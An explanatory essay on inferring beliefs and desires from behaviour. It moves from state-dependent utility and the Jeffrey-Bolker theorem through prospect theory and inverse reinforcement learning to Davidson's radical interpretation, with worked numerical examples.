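In Tsakas's main example, a neurological disease has left a man completely paralysed, and his wife doesn't know whether he will recover within the year. She is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. With the policy, she is $10,000 worse off if he recovers and $90,000 better off if he doesn't. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both events, her credence in his recovery is 0.90. But she may well think that money would do her little good if he remained paralysed, and then her credence could be far lower. Offering her money as an incentive to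 report her credence truthfully doesn't solve the problem. Under the quadratic scoring rule, even if she had no aversion to risk, she would skew her report towards the event in which she values money more, and the binarized rule has the same fault.

The economist Edi Karni tried several ways around this problem. *On State-Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (1983), written with David Schmeidler and Karl Vind, adds the preferences that the agent would have if the states had certain stipulated probabilities. For example, we could ask Ana to imagine that the chance of rain is exactly one half. If a dollar is worth the same to her in any weather, she should then be indifferent between $1 if it rains and $1 if it stays dry. If a dollar is worth twice as much to her in dry weather, she should need $2 if it rains to match $1 if it stays dry. Her answer gives the ratio of r to d,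 which together with her real preferences gives her real credence. Schervish and his co-authors similarly let the agent compare a lottery in one state with a lottery in another.

These methods work in theory, but they use preferences that no choice could display. Nobody can offer Ana a choice between a dollar in the rain and a dollar in dry weather, since nobody controls the weather, and she can't adopt a new credence on request. Karni's *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent* (1999) relies on real payments instead. It assumes that utility has a limit in each state, and the estimate approaches the true credence as the payments grow indefinitely. Tsakas points out that the experimenter then has to pay enormous sums or go back to hypothetical questions.

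In the 1960s, Jacques Drèze instead considered agents who can influence which state comes about, because the trouble someone takes to bring about a state is evidence of how much she values it. This can work for a patient who can exercise or give up smoking, but not when the question is about something that has already happened.

### A bet about something else

Tsakas proposes in the *Review of Economic Studies* asking the wife about a second event, which he calls a proxy. She has no stake in whether it happens once she knows how her husband is.

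Suppose the husband unknowingly takes part in a trial of a promising new drug. He has an even chance of receiving the drug or a placebo, and the experimenter tells his wife this, but not which he received. The experimenter then asks her how likely it is that her husband had the drug if he recovers, and how likely it is if he remains paralysed. The experimenter pays for the first answer only if the husband recovers, and for the second only if he doesn't.

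If the prizes are paid only when her husband recovers, we can work out her odds without knowing how much a dollar is worth to her. Suppose she is indifferent between getting $1 if he recovers and had the drug, and getting $4 if he recovers and had the placebo. The value she places on a dollar if he recovers is a factor in the expected value of both prizes, so it cancels. Her odds that he had the drug, given that he recovers, are therefore 4 to 1.

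In Tsakas's example she answers 0.80 to the first question and 0.40 to the second. Let q be her credence that he will recover, now that he is in the trial. Overall, her credence that he had the drug must come to the announced one half:

0.80q + 0.40(1 − q) = 0.50

The only solution is q = 0.25, and the rest of her credences follow.

| | Recovers | Remains paralysed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
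| Had the drug | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Had the placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

A placebo makes no difference to his chances, so her credence in recovery given the placebo is the one she had before the trial came up. It is 0.05/0.50, or 0.10, whereas the insurance policy had suggested 0.90. Once we know her credence, we can also use the policy to learn about her desires, since she can be indifferent about it only if a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't. Tsakas evidently chose such extreme numbers for clarity rather than realism, but they show how far wrong the usual assumption could be.

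A proxy has to satisfy four conditions. First, she must have no stake in it once she knows the outcome she cares about, which would fail if the drug had lasting side effects. Second, some result of the proxy must leave her original belief unchanged, as the placebo does here. (If the husband knew about the trial, the placebo might improve his health by cheering him up.) Third, she must accept the announced chance. Fourth, she must think that the proxy and the outcome are connected. If she thought the drug useless, she would answer 0.50 to both questions, and every value of q would solve the equation. With more than two outcomes, this last condition becomes linear independence, which means that her credences about the proxy given any one outcome must not be a sum of multiples of those given the others.

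As Tsakas says, we can test only the last of the four by looking at her choices, and only if we already assume the first. Some patterns of preference would show that an event is not a proxy, but none could prove that it is one.

The answer depends on the untested conditions. Suppose she gives the same two answers but privately suspects that the doctors favour the sicker patients, so her credence that her husband had the drug is 0.60 rather than 0.50. Then q is 0.50, and her credence in recovery given the placebo is 0.50 × 0.20/0.40, which is 0.25. An experimenter who assumed she believed the announced chance would still calculate 0.10. He could not check that assumption by having her bet directly on whether her husband had the drug, because the drug is connected with his recovery, which she cares about.

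Tsakas compares his method to the use of instrumental variables in statistics, where a researcher replaces an assumption that is hard to defend with a more defensible one about a carefully chosen additional variable. The comparison is fair, because it is far more believable that she doesn't care which pill her recovered husband took than that she values money equally whether or not he recovers. An experimenter who doubts one proxy can also pick another. For example, if half of all men are known to carry a gene that affects only recovery, the experimenter can use the gene instead of the pill and avoid any placebo effect.

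If nothing suitable exists, he can make a proxy. He asks a group of doctors for predictions and puts a green ball in an urn for each one who expects recovery and a red ball for each one who doesn't. He then adds meaningless balls, half green and half red. He draws a ball and tells the wife that it is green and what share of the green balls stand for real predictions. He then asks her how likely the ball is to stand for a real prediction, first supposing that her husband recovers and then supposing that he doesn't. She can have any opinion about how good the doctors are, as long as she thinks their predictions contain some information.

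In all these versions, though, the experimenter can infer one of her credences only because he already assumes another, namely that she believes the announced chance. He also talks to her in a language they share.

### Ranking propositions instead of acts

Savage's agent has credences about one sort of thing, such as the weather, and utilities for another, such as sums of money. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey attached both to propositions. He treated the agent's own acts as propositions too, such as that she takes an umbrella. An agent prefers one proposition to another if, roughly, she would rather get the news that the first is true than the news that the second is.

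This deals with Ana's fair, because "I have a dollar and it rains" and "I have a dollar and it stays dry" are two propositions with separate places in her ranking, and nobody has to assume that they are equally good. The theory also doesn't need acts with impossible consequences. These are attractions, and Hattiangadi and Stefánsson note that both Lewis and Davidson relied on Jeffrey's version of decision theory when they wrote about interpretation.

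Jeffrey's word for the degree of desire attached to a proposition is desirability, written V. The desirability of a proposition is an average over the different ways in which it could be true, weighted by how likely each would be if it were true. For two propositions X and Y that cannot both be true,

V(X or Y) = [P(X)V(X) + P(Y)V(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)]

The news that either X or Y is true is therefore never better than both the news that X is true and the news that Y is true, and never worse than both. A tautology is true however things turn out, so it is no news, and for convenience we can set its desirability at 0. Good news then has positive desirability and bad news has negative desirability.

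Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, adds the further advantage that a prospect's calculated desirability is the same however one divides up the possibilities. Savage's formula is sure to give the right answer only if the states and consequences are detailed enough to settle everything the agent cares about, and people never face decisions in that form.

The mathematician Ethan Bolker found conditions on a ranking of propositions under which a credence function and a desirability function of this kind must exist. The least obvious is impartiality. If two equally good propositions are each joined by "or" to a third that is better or worse, and the two combinations are also equally good, then the two propositions must be equally likely, because each dilutes the third to the same extent. Impartiality requires this test to give the same result whichever third proposition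 is used. Bolker (1998), in notes for a talk at a symposium in Jeffrey's honour, compared this axiom to the parallel postulate in geometry and called it a thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles.

### How a belief can reverse while every preference stays put

Bolker also proved that the credences are not unique. Let P and V represent someone's preferences, with the tautology at 0. Pick a positive number a, and pick a number c for which cV(X) + 1 is positive for every proposition X. (If desirabilities come ever closer to some limit, cV(X) + 1 must not shrink towards zero either.) Then

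P′(X) = P(X) × (cV(X) + 1)

V′(X) = aV(X) / (cV(X) + 1)

represent the same preferences just as well. With a positive c, good news becomes more likely and bad news less likely, and the desirabilities shift to compensate.

Nadia is waiting for the result of her annual review. She might get a promotion, lose her job, or carry on as before. Her credences are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and her desirabilities are 1, −0.8 and 0. The average desirability, weighted by credence, is 0.4 − 0.4 + 0 = 0, as it should be for the tautology. Now let a = 1 and c = 0.5. The table lists everything she can rank, from best to worst.

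| Proposition | P | V | P′ | V′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promotion | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| Promotion or no change | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.57 |
| No change | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Promotion or dismissal | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Any of the three | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dismissal or no change | 0.6 | −0.67 | 0.4 | −1 |
| Dismissal | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.3 | −1.33 |

Both columns of desirabilities rank the seven propositions in the same order, with the same ties. But in the first description Nadia thinks dismissal is the most likely result, and in the second she thinks promotion is. A friend would have good reason to prepare her for the worst only if the second description were correct.

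Multiplying out the first formula gives P′(X) = P(X) + cP(X)V(X). Both terms add up over exclusive propositions, and the second is 0 for the tautology, so the new credences still sum to 1. Multiplying the two formulas together cancels cV(X) + 1 and leaves P′(X)V′(X) = aP(X)V(X). The products of credence and desirability change only by the constant factor a, so the averaging rule still holds. As long as cV(X) + 1 is positive, V′ rises whenever V rises, so the preference order stays the same.

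When a = 1.5, promotion keeps its desirability of 1 and no change stays at 0, but dismissal falls from −0.8 to −2. Since the zero and the unit are the same as before, the difference is not just a change of scale, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The second Nadia dreads dismissal more than twice as much as the first, and thinks it less likely.

Even so, there is much less freedom here than with Savage's acts, where any positive credences would fit the preferences. Once we fix the zero and the unit, only c can vary. For Nadia, c must lie between −1 and 1.25, so her credence in promotion can be anything between 0 and 0.9. Her credence in no change stays at 0.1, because the multiplier cV + 1 equals 1 for a proposition with a desirability of 0. Ramsey's ethically neutral coin was useful for much the same reason.

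Nadia's three cases only illustrate the transformation, because Bolker's theorem doesn't apply to them. It requires an atomless set of propositions, in which every proposition with a credence above zero can be split endlessly into smaller ones that also have credences above zero. "Promotion" would split into "promotion and the coin lands heads" and "promotion and the coin lands tails", for example. With only three cases, some credences and desirabilities fit the ranking even though no choice of a and c would produce them. Credences of 0.3 in promotion, 0.3 in dismissal and 0.4 in no change, with desirabilities of 1, −1 and 0, also put all seven propositions in the right order. An atomless set provides enough comparisons to rule out these alternatives, leaving only the choice of a and c open. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, regards atomlessness and completeness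 as the only structural assumptions Bolker needs. He finds both plausible if they mean only that a rational person's preferences could be extended to satisfy them, not that she already has all of those preferences.

The reversal, however, generalizes beyond the small example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a theorem by the mathematician Cesáreo Villegas, which implies that two credence functions on an atomless set are identical if they agree on which of any two propositions is likelier. So if two different credence functions on such a set both fit someone's preferences, they rank some pair of propositions in opposite orders of likelihood.

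Hattiangadi and Stefánsson go further and suggest that this reversal happens to nearly any two propositions that are neither close to neutral nor almost certain. Their example pairs the proposition that it will snow in London and Karla will have a successful career with the same proposition about Copenhagen. Their claim seems too strong. If Karla doesn't care where it snows, the two propositions are about equally desirable, so the transformation multiplies both credences by about the same factor, and whichever was clearly likelier remains so. A reversal requires a difference in desirability, and a bigger difference makes more reversals possible. Joyce is right that the problem affects propositions at opposite ends of a person's ranking. These are often the ones we most want to know about, since we judge whether someone is a pessimist by comparing her credence in what she hopes for with her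 credence in what she fears.

### Wanting things without limit

The range of c depends on how good and how bad things can get. Nadia's best news has a desirability of 1, so c must be greater than −1. If some piece of news had a desirability of 100, c would have to be above −0.01, and if some had a desirability of −100, c would have to be below 0.01. If desirability had no limit in either direction, any negative c would make cV + 1 negative for some sufficiently desirable proposition, and any positive c would do the same for some sufficiently undesirable one. In that case c must be 0, so the credences are unique, and so are the desirabilities apart from the unit.

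Uniqueness therefore requires unbounded preferences, which Joyce thinks are never rational because of puzzles like the St Petersburg game. In this game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is worth 2 units of utility if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility (a half of 2, a quarter of 4, an eighth of 8), so the total is infinite. An agent with unbounded preferences would give up any finite prize to play one round, even though she is certain to win only a finite amount.

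Joyce's other objection is less technical but stronger. If credences were unique only for people with unlimited desires, a person with moderate desires would have no definite opinion on whether her best hopes were more likely than her worst fears, and she could form one just by wanting things more intensely. Joyce finds this absurd. He says that a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire can still think some events unlikely and take one thing as evidence for another.

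### Adding belief as a separate input

Joyce concludes that the theory relies too heavily on preference. To fix this, he gives the observer a second list, which records, for any two propositions, which one the agent is more confident in. He doesn't derive this ranking from her preferences or anything else.

The second list must meet its own conditions, most of which go back to Bruno de Finetti. The agent can compare any two propositions, her comparisons are transitive, and nothing is less likely than a contradiction. If a third proposition is incompatible with both of the others, joining it to each of them with "or" doesn't change which is more likely. Villegas proved that if the ranking is also continuous and atomless, exactly one credence function fits it.

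The two lists must also agree with each other, because preferences reveal some comparisons of likelihood. Suppose that Z is better than both X and Y and incompatible with each, and that X is at least as good as Y. If the agent prefers "Y or Z" to "X or Z", she must think Y less likely than X, since Y is no better than X but lowers the value of the disjunction less. Joyce requires her confidence ranking to respect every such comparison. He then proves that one credence function fits both lists, together with a matching desirability function.

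Very little information about belief is enough to remove the remaining freedom. If P and V are any description that fits the preferences, and we know the true credence P* in a single proposition X that is not neutral, then

c = [P*(X) − P(X)] / [P(X)V(X)]

If we learn that Nadia's credence in promotion is really 0.6, c is (0.6 − 0.4)/(0.4 × 1), or 0.5, and her other credences follow. If we learn only that she thinks promotion more likely than dismissal, c must be above 0.125, which rules out half of its range. In an atomless set, further comparisons narrow the range to a single value.

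Richard Bradley has proposed keeping preference as the only input but expanding the record to include preferences about conditionals. Someone might prefer learning that there will be white wine if there is chicken for dinner to learning that there will be beer if there is beef. A ranking that includes conditionals determines a unique set of credences. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that no choice could reveal a preference between conditionals. A guest who chooses between chicken with white wine and beef with beer is choosing between two dinners, not two conditionals. Joyce objects to the proof's assumption that for any X and Y there is some Z such that the agent is indifferent between X and the combination of Y and Z.

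Whether Joyce's remedy counts as a solution depends on what one wanted from the theorem. Ramsey and Savage hoped to derive the laws of rational belief from the laws of rational preference, and Joyce shows that this fails in Jeffrey's theory. A person with bounded desires can have faultless preferences but be more confident in X than in Y and more confident in not-X than in not-Y, which no credence function allows. Joyce accepts that belief has its own rules. Elliott (2024), in *Measurement of Subjective Probability*, likewise separates attempts to measure belief through its relations to other beliefs from attempts to do so through preference and choice.

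An interpreter who starts with behaviour alone is trying to find out what is on the second list. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson make this complaint as part of a wider case against basing radical interpretation on decision theory. The interpreter could ask Nadia whether she thinks promotion is more likely than dismissal, but he would have to understand her answer.

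## What if the agent does not choose rationally?

Every method so far has assumed that people rank their options by expected utility, which is a rule for combining beliefs and desires. Nobody can observe which rule people use, just as nobody can observe the beliefs and desires themselves, and under a different rule the same choices point to different beliefs.

Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, showed that this is true even of someone whose preferences meet all the conditions of a representation theorem. Suppose the theorem gives Ana a credence of 1/3 in rain. We could instead describe her beliefs on a scale from 1 to 10, by multiplying each credence by nine and adding one. Her belief in rain is then 4 and her belief in dry weather is 7. These add up to 11, although she is certain that it will be one or the other and certainty is only 10, so her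 beliefs no longer obey the laws of probability. Now suppose that she ranks acts by

Σₛ (b(s) − 1) × U(a, s)

where b(s) is her belief in s on the new scale. For every act this is nine times the expected utility, so she has exactly the same preferences as before. The theorem therefore shows that Ana has probabilities for beliefs only if we already assume that she maximises expected utility.

One could reply that nothing about Ana has changed, because the new rule subtracts the 1 that the new scale added. In *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Elliott asks when two such descriptions are different psychological theories and when they are different notations for the same theory. Ana's two descriptions seem to be different notations, but psychologists have proposed other rules that are plainly different theories.

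### A low credence or a low weight

The best-known model of non-rational choice comes from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, people multiply the value of a prize by a decision weight, which depends on the prize's probability but isn't equal to it. The weight is typically higher than the probability when the probability is small, and lower when it is large.

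Ruth valued a one-in-four chance of a dollar at 20¢. If weighting is the explanation, she gave a small chance too little weight. We now have three accounts of why she valued it that way.

| | Credence in winning | Weight in her decision | Utility of 20¢ (a dollar = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Odd belief | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Odd taste | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Odd weighting | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

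Ramsey's coin tosses can rule out the odd taste, but they can't distinguish an odd belief from an odd weighting if Ruth gives an even chance a weight of one half. His formula would yield 0.20 in both cases, which he would call her credence. When the Stanford students treated a one-in-four chance as about 0.21, they may have misjudged the die, or judged it correctly and given the chance too little weight. A lesson about dice might correct a mistaken belief, but someone with an odd weighting could accept the lesson and go on betting as before.

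People who weight probabilities in this way often break Savage's conditions too, and then his theorem doesn't apply to them. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson count this as a separate objection to basing interpretation on decision theory, because even if the theorems gave a unique answer for agents who meet their conditions, they might not give one for ordinary people.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

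Computer scientists face the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and a reward function specifies how much reward each action brings in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and tries to work out the reward function. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the field to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell and compare it with a branch of econometrics that independently developed very similar mathematics. In the largest published application they know of, researchers inferred what travellers care about from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

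Most of these methods allow for mistakes by assuming that people are noisily rational. The chance that someone takes action a is proportional to

exp(k × Q(a))

where Q(a) is the total reward she can expect after doing a, and k measures how reliably she picks the better option. When k is 0 she chooses at random, and when k is large she almost always chooses what is best for her. If a driver takes the motorway nine times out of ten and a side road otherwise, k multiplied by the difference in value between the two roads must be the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. She may care a great deal which road she takes but choose carelessly, or care only a little and choose carefully. If k is the same for all her decisions, this affects only the unit in which we measure reward. But if she drives carelessly and shops carefully, an observer who assumes a single k will misjudge how much she cares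 about roads compared with groceries.

Even an observer who knows the agent's decision rule exactly cannot work out all of its rewards, beliefs and attitude to delay from its behaviour. For an agent with ten situations and three possible actions in each, a complete record of behaviour provides 20 independent numbers, but by Rawat and Rust's count, describing the agent's rewards, beliefs and attitude to delay takes 321.

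For example, suppose a commuter can cross a river by ferry, which gets her to work on time nine days in ten, or by bridge, which does six days in ten. One reward function gives her 1 for arriving on time. Another gives her 0.9 for taking the ferry and 0.6 for taking the bridge, and nothing for arriving on time. She takes the ferry either way. If the ferry then becomes so unreliable that it is on time only three days in ten, a commuter who wants to be punctual will switch to the bridge and one who likes ferries will not. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing an agent in two environments can identify the reward function up to a constant, if the environments work differently enough. But the observer still has to know what the agent expects in each environment. If the commuter keeps taking the ferry, she may like ferries or may not have heard about the delays.

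Economists usually deal with this by assuming that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, as Mosteller and Nogee did. Others assume what the reward is, as Preston and Baratta did. Anderson and colleagues, whose work Rawat and Rust describe, assumed that professional tennis players care only about winning the game, which let them infer what the players believed about the effects of serving in different directions. That assumption is reasonable for professional tennis, but few other activities have a goal that everyone knows in advance.

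### Any goal fits any behaviour

The most general result about unknown rules is in Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, a complete specification of what the agent does in every situation, and it contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits a policy π if p(R) = π.

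They then assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly. Take Felix, a club chess player who overrates attacks. The observer knows what Felix would play in every possible position, so the observer would learn nothing from watching more of his games.

Any reward function fits what Felix does. For example, we can pair a reward function that gives him a point for every pawn he loses with a planner that produces his actual moves whatever reward function it is given. Armstrong and Mindermann rightly call this proof trivial, but it shows that Felix's behaviour alone can't rule out any account of what he wants.

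A planner like that seems contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that the usual scientific preference for simple explanations over contrived ones doesn't help here. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, called its Kolmogorov complexity, and compare pairs such as these.

| Pair | How Felix chooses | What Felix wants |
| --- | --- | --- |
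| Reasonable | Looks for strong moves but overrates attacks | To win |
| Indifferent | Makes these moves whatever he wants | Nothing |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | A point for each move that he in fact makes |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | To lose a point for each move that he in fact makes |
| Reversed | Plans for the opposite of whatever he wants, overrating attacks as he does so | To lose |

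Given any pair that fits, one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", yields Felix's policy. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But given the policy, a few lines of code are enough to write down the indifferent, greedy or anti-greedy pair. If K is complexity and c stands for the length of those few lines,

K(indifferent pair) ≤ K(π) + c

and the same holds for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. All three are therefore about as simple as any explanation of Felix could be.

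The reversed pair, (−p, −R), needs a different argument. The planner −p does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Applying −p to −R therefore gives the same policy as applying p to R, because the two minus signs cancel. On this interpretation, Felix wants to lose but systematically does the opposite of what would make him lose. The program for this pair is only two minus signs longer than the reasonable one, so we cannot use a preference for simplicity to tell whether Felix wants to win or to lose.

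The complexity of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the reasonable pair is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their result holds in any language that can express operations like negation briefly, as any sensible language can. They also consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, limiting the complexity of the planner or the reward alone, and requiring the two to be about equally complex, but none of these solves the problem.

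They conjecture that the reasonable pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because a full account of someone's biases has to include a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, between people, and even in one person after hearing an argument. A pair that matches such judgements therefore contains information about whoever made them, as well as about the agent.

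This conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. The shortest program that reproduces Felix's moves may well work by searching for winning positions. The indifferent pair would then contain that search, and would differ from the reasonable pair mainly in not describing it as the pursuit of a goal. A preference for simplicity could still lead us to the right mechanism, but it would not be enough to determine which part of the mechanism to call the reward, or whether to put a minus sign in front of it.

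### How far a wrong model leads astray

In practice, researchers restrict the planner by choosing a model of how people plan, and hope that it is close enough. If people's mistakes were random, they would tend to average out, but systematic mistakes do not. For example, a method that assumes noisy rationality will infer that someone who stays up too late every night and regrets it every morning doesn't much value sleep.

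Skalse and Abate (2024) showed in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for the three models of an agent's choices that researchers use most, a nearly correct model doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward function. They measured the difference between reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1. If the observer is even slightly wrong about how the agent discounts later rewards or how the environment works, the observer can't guarantee any upper limit on the error below 0.5.

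Such a small mistake could matter if, for example, a reward function gives someone 900 points for entering a café and takes away 1,000 when she leaves a moment later. If each moment's delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.90, the loss of 1,000 counts as 900 when she enters, and the two cancel. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.90 has no evidence for or against this gain and loss, since at that factor they make no difference to what she does. But if the factor is actually 0.91, each visit counts as a net loss of 10 points, which could outweigh everything else she cares about.

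Few people have desires like that, and these results concern the worst case. Proving that accuracy is not guaranteed doesn't show that large errors are common. Still, Skalse and Abate report that their conclusions remain largely the same when they restrict which reward functions the agent might have. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found that wrong models of human behaviour can cause large errors and that more accurate models reduce them.

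Some researchers have responded by trying to learn less. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) does not try to recover a player's exact reward function, but looks for one that would lead to approximately the same best responses. An agent's behaviour also fits several models of how it thinks the world works, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions remain possible in a new situation given that uncertainty. These aims are sensible for predicting an agent but less useful for helping Felix, because the reasonable and reversed pairs predict the same moves and call for opposite kinds of help.

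### Where the missing assumptions could come from

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and when they are being foolish, and their judgements often agree. Since behaviour alone cannot support such judgements, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They compare their result to David Hume's claim that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is", and call the shared assumptions "normative assumptions". The principle of charity, which Davidson and Lewis proposed for interpreting people in general, is a normative assumption in this sense.

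The comparison with Hume may overstate the point. Whether Felix wants to win seems to be a fact about Felix, not a value judgement, even if his moves don't reveal it. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which evidence beyond behaviour could settle what an agent wants. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only one possible hand could beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by losing, and has concluded from his confidence that he holds the winning hand. As with Jay and the party, the two explanations give her opposite beliefs and opposite desires, and she is rational in both.

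If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether it calculates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when those chances are high or low. But we would first have to establish that a variable named "probability of winning" really represents the probability of winning. This is even harder for a human brain, whose states aren't labelled.

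Observing an agent in varied settings helps with the commuter, because that case assumes a known planner. It does not help with Felix, because an indifferent planner can reproduce whatever an agent does in any number of settings. Varied settings become more useful if we assume that an agent makes the same kinds of mistake in all of them. We could then study how someone plans in tasks where we know what she wants, such as games played for money, and use the result to infer what she wants elsewhere. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner and the reward function in separate steps but, according to Skalse and Abate, ran into significant practical difficulties.

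The alternative, as Skalse and Abate noted in their earlier *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), is to build known human errors into the model by hand. Owain Evans and colleagues did this for people who give too much weight to immediate rewards, and inferred the bias and the preferences together. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) extends the approach to biases that involve attention. These models can separate a bias from a preference because they allow only a few kinds of bias. The evidence that those biases are real comes from psychological experiments, and the psychologists who ran them had to assume they knew what their subjects wanted.

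### Behaviour without reasons

Some behaviour may need no explanation in terms of beliefs and desires. A woman who writes last year's date on a form in early January doesn't believe it is still last year, and she has nothing to gain from the mistake. She does it out of habit, and may do it again on the next form even after someone points it out. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, she has an indifferent planner for this one act. The indifferent pair is absurd as an account of Felix's chess because it treats every move he makes as an act of this kind.

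In *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, Browning and Theunissen (2026) ask how language models can be so impressive and yet behave in ways that seem so irrational. They point out that social scientists have long faced a similar puzzle about unfamiliar cultures, and they recommend the pragmatic and pluralist approaches that social scientists developed in response. They argue that these approaches also help us recognise when behaviour really is irrational and when it is better explained without appealing to reasons.

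Interpreters can defend almost any theory about what an agent wants if they may dismiss whatever behaviour does not fit it as a habit or a malfunction, but if they may never do so, they must invent a strange belief to explain every slip of the pen. A reasonable test of whether behaviour is chosen for reasons is whether it changes when the agent learns something relevant or has more to gain by acting differently, though people also fail to respond because they have misunderstood what they were told. The interpreter may also have misunderstood the agent. For example, an anthropologist who finds a ritual irrational may have mistranslated what the participants say it is for.

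## Why is the content of an attitude a third unknown?

An experimenter who offers a subject a bet describes it in words and assumes that she understands them as he does. Davidson came to see this assumption as a serious gap in decision theory. A subject choosing between two options is usually choosing between two sentences, so an experimenter who is wrong about what a sentence means to her will also be wrong about her credences and utilities. He can't find out what she means first and measure her attitudes afterwards, because he has to work out what she means partly from what she believes.

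The philosopher W. V. O. Quine asked how anyone could translate a completely unknown language with only the speakers' behaviour to go on. He called this radical translation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* presents his example, in which a rabbit runs past and a speaker utters "Gavagai". The translator guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit". She tests her guess by asking "Gavagai?" when another rabbit appears and when an owl does, noting whether the speaker assents or dissents. If the same stimulations prompt him to assent to "Gavagai" and her to assent to "Lo, a rabbit", the two sentences have what Quine called the same stimulus meaning. But wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of a rabbit. A second translator, who suspects that these people don't believe in whole objects, could translate the sentence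 as "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part" and pass every test the first passes. The translators disagree about what the speaker means because they attribute different beliefs to him.

### Holding a sentence true

In *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974), Davidson, who had been Quine's student, pointed out that this problem resembles the one Ramsey had solved for bets. A choice results from what an agent believes and what she wants. Similarly, whether a speaker holds a sentence true depends on what she believes and what she takes the sentence to mean. An interpreter may be able to tell that the speaker holds it true, perhaps because she says it in earnest, without knowing what it means or which belief it expresses.

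Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) gives an example. A ketch sails past, and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Both boats have a tall mast and a shorter one behind it, but the shorter mast stands behind the rudder post on a yawl and in front of it on a ketch. Your companion may have misjudged where the shorter mast is, in which case she uses "yawl" in the usual way and has a false belief about the boat. Or she may have seen the mast's position correctly and use "yawl" for boats that you call ketches, in which case her belief is true but her vocabulary is unusual.

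Her desires are also in question. If she adds that she has always wanted a yawl, she wants a yawl on the first explanation and a ketch on the second.

### Charity and its price

Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that Davidson thought an interpreter could break the circle by "holding one factor steady", namely belief. The interpreter assumes that the speaker believes roughly what he believes about their surroundings. If she holds an unknown sentence true when he thinks it is raining and false when he thinks it is dry, he takes the sentence to be true if and only if it is raining. Mosteller and Nogee did much the same when they used the stated odds in place of their players' credences.

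This is the principle of charity, which Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, traces to Quine's advice that when an assertion seems startlingly false, the likely cause is a hidden difference of language. Davidson went further and made charity a condition of interpreting anyone. His version requires the speaker's attitudes to fit together in a largely rational way, which he later called coherence, and her beliefs to be largely true, which he called correspondence. He denied that charity could lead an interpreter into massive error, because until the interpreter has matched most of the speaker's sentences with his own, there is nothing definite for her to be mistaken about.

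That argument doesn't rule out smaller errors on his part. Suppose your companion did misjudge the boat. An interpreter who always chose the reading that made her right would decide that "yawl" was her word for a ketch. He would miss her mistake, and if he wanted to buy her the yawl she had always wanted, he would buy a ketch.

Davidson therefore makes room for mistakes that the interpreter can explain. A speaker who saw the boat from far away in bad light may well have misjudged it, but one who saw it clearly more probably uses the word differently. He also thinks agreement about general regularities matters more than agreement about particular cases, and agreement about what anyone can see matters more than agreement about what people have to infer. Quine allowed for differences more readily, since his translator ascribes the beliefs he imagines he would have had in the speaker's place.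 Rabinowicz (2002), in *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation*, thinks Davidson was less willing to allow for differences in beliefs than in needs and values.

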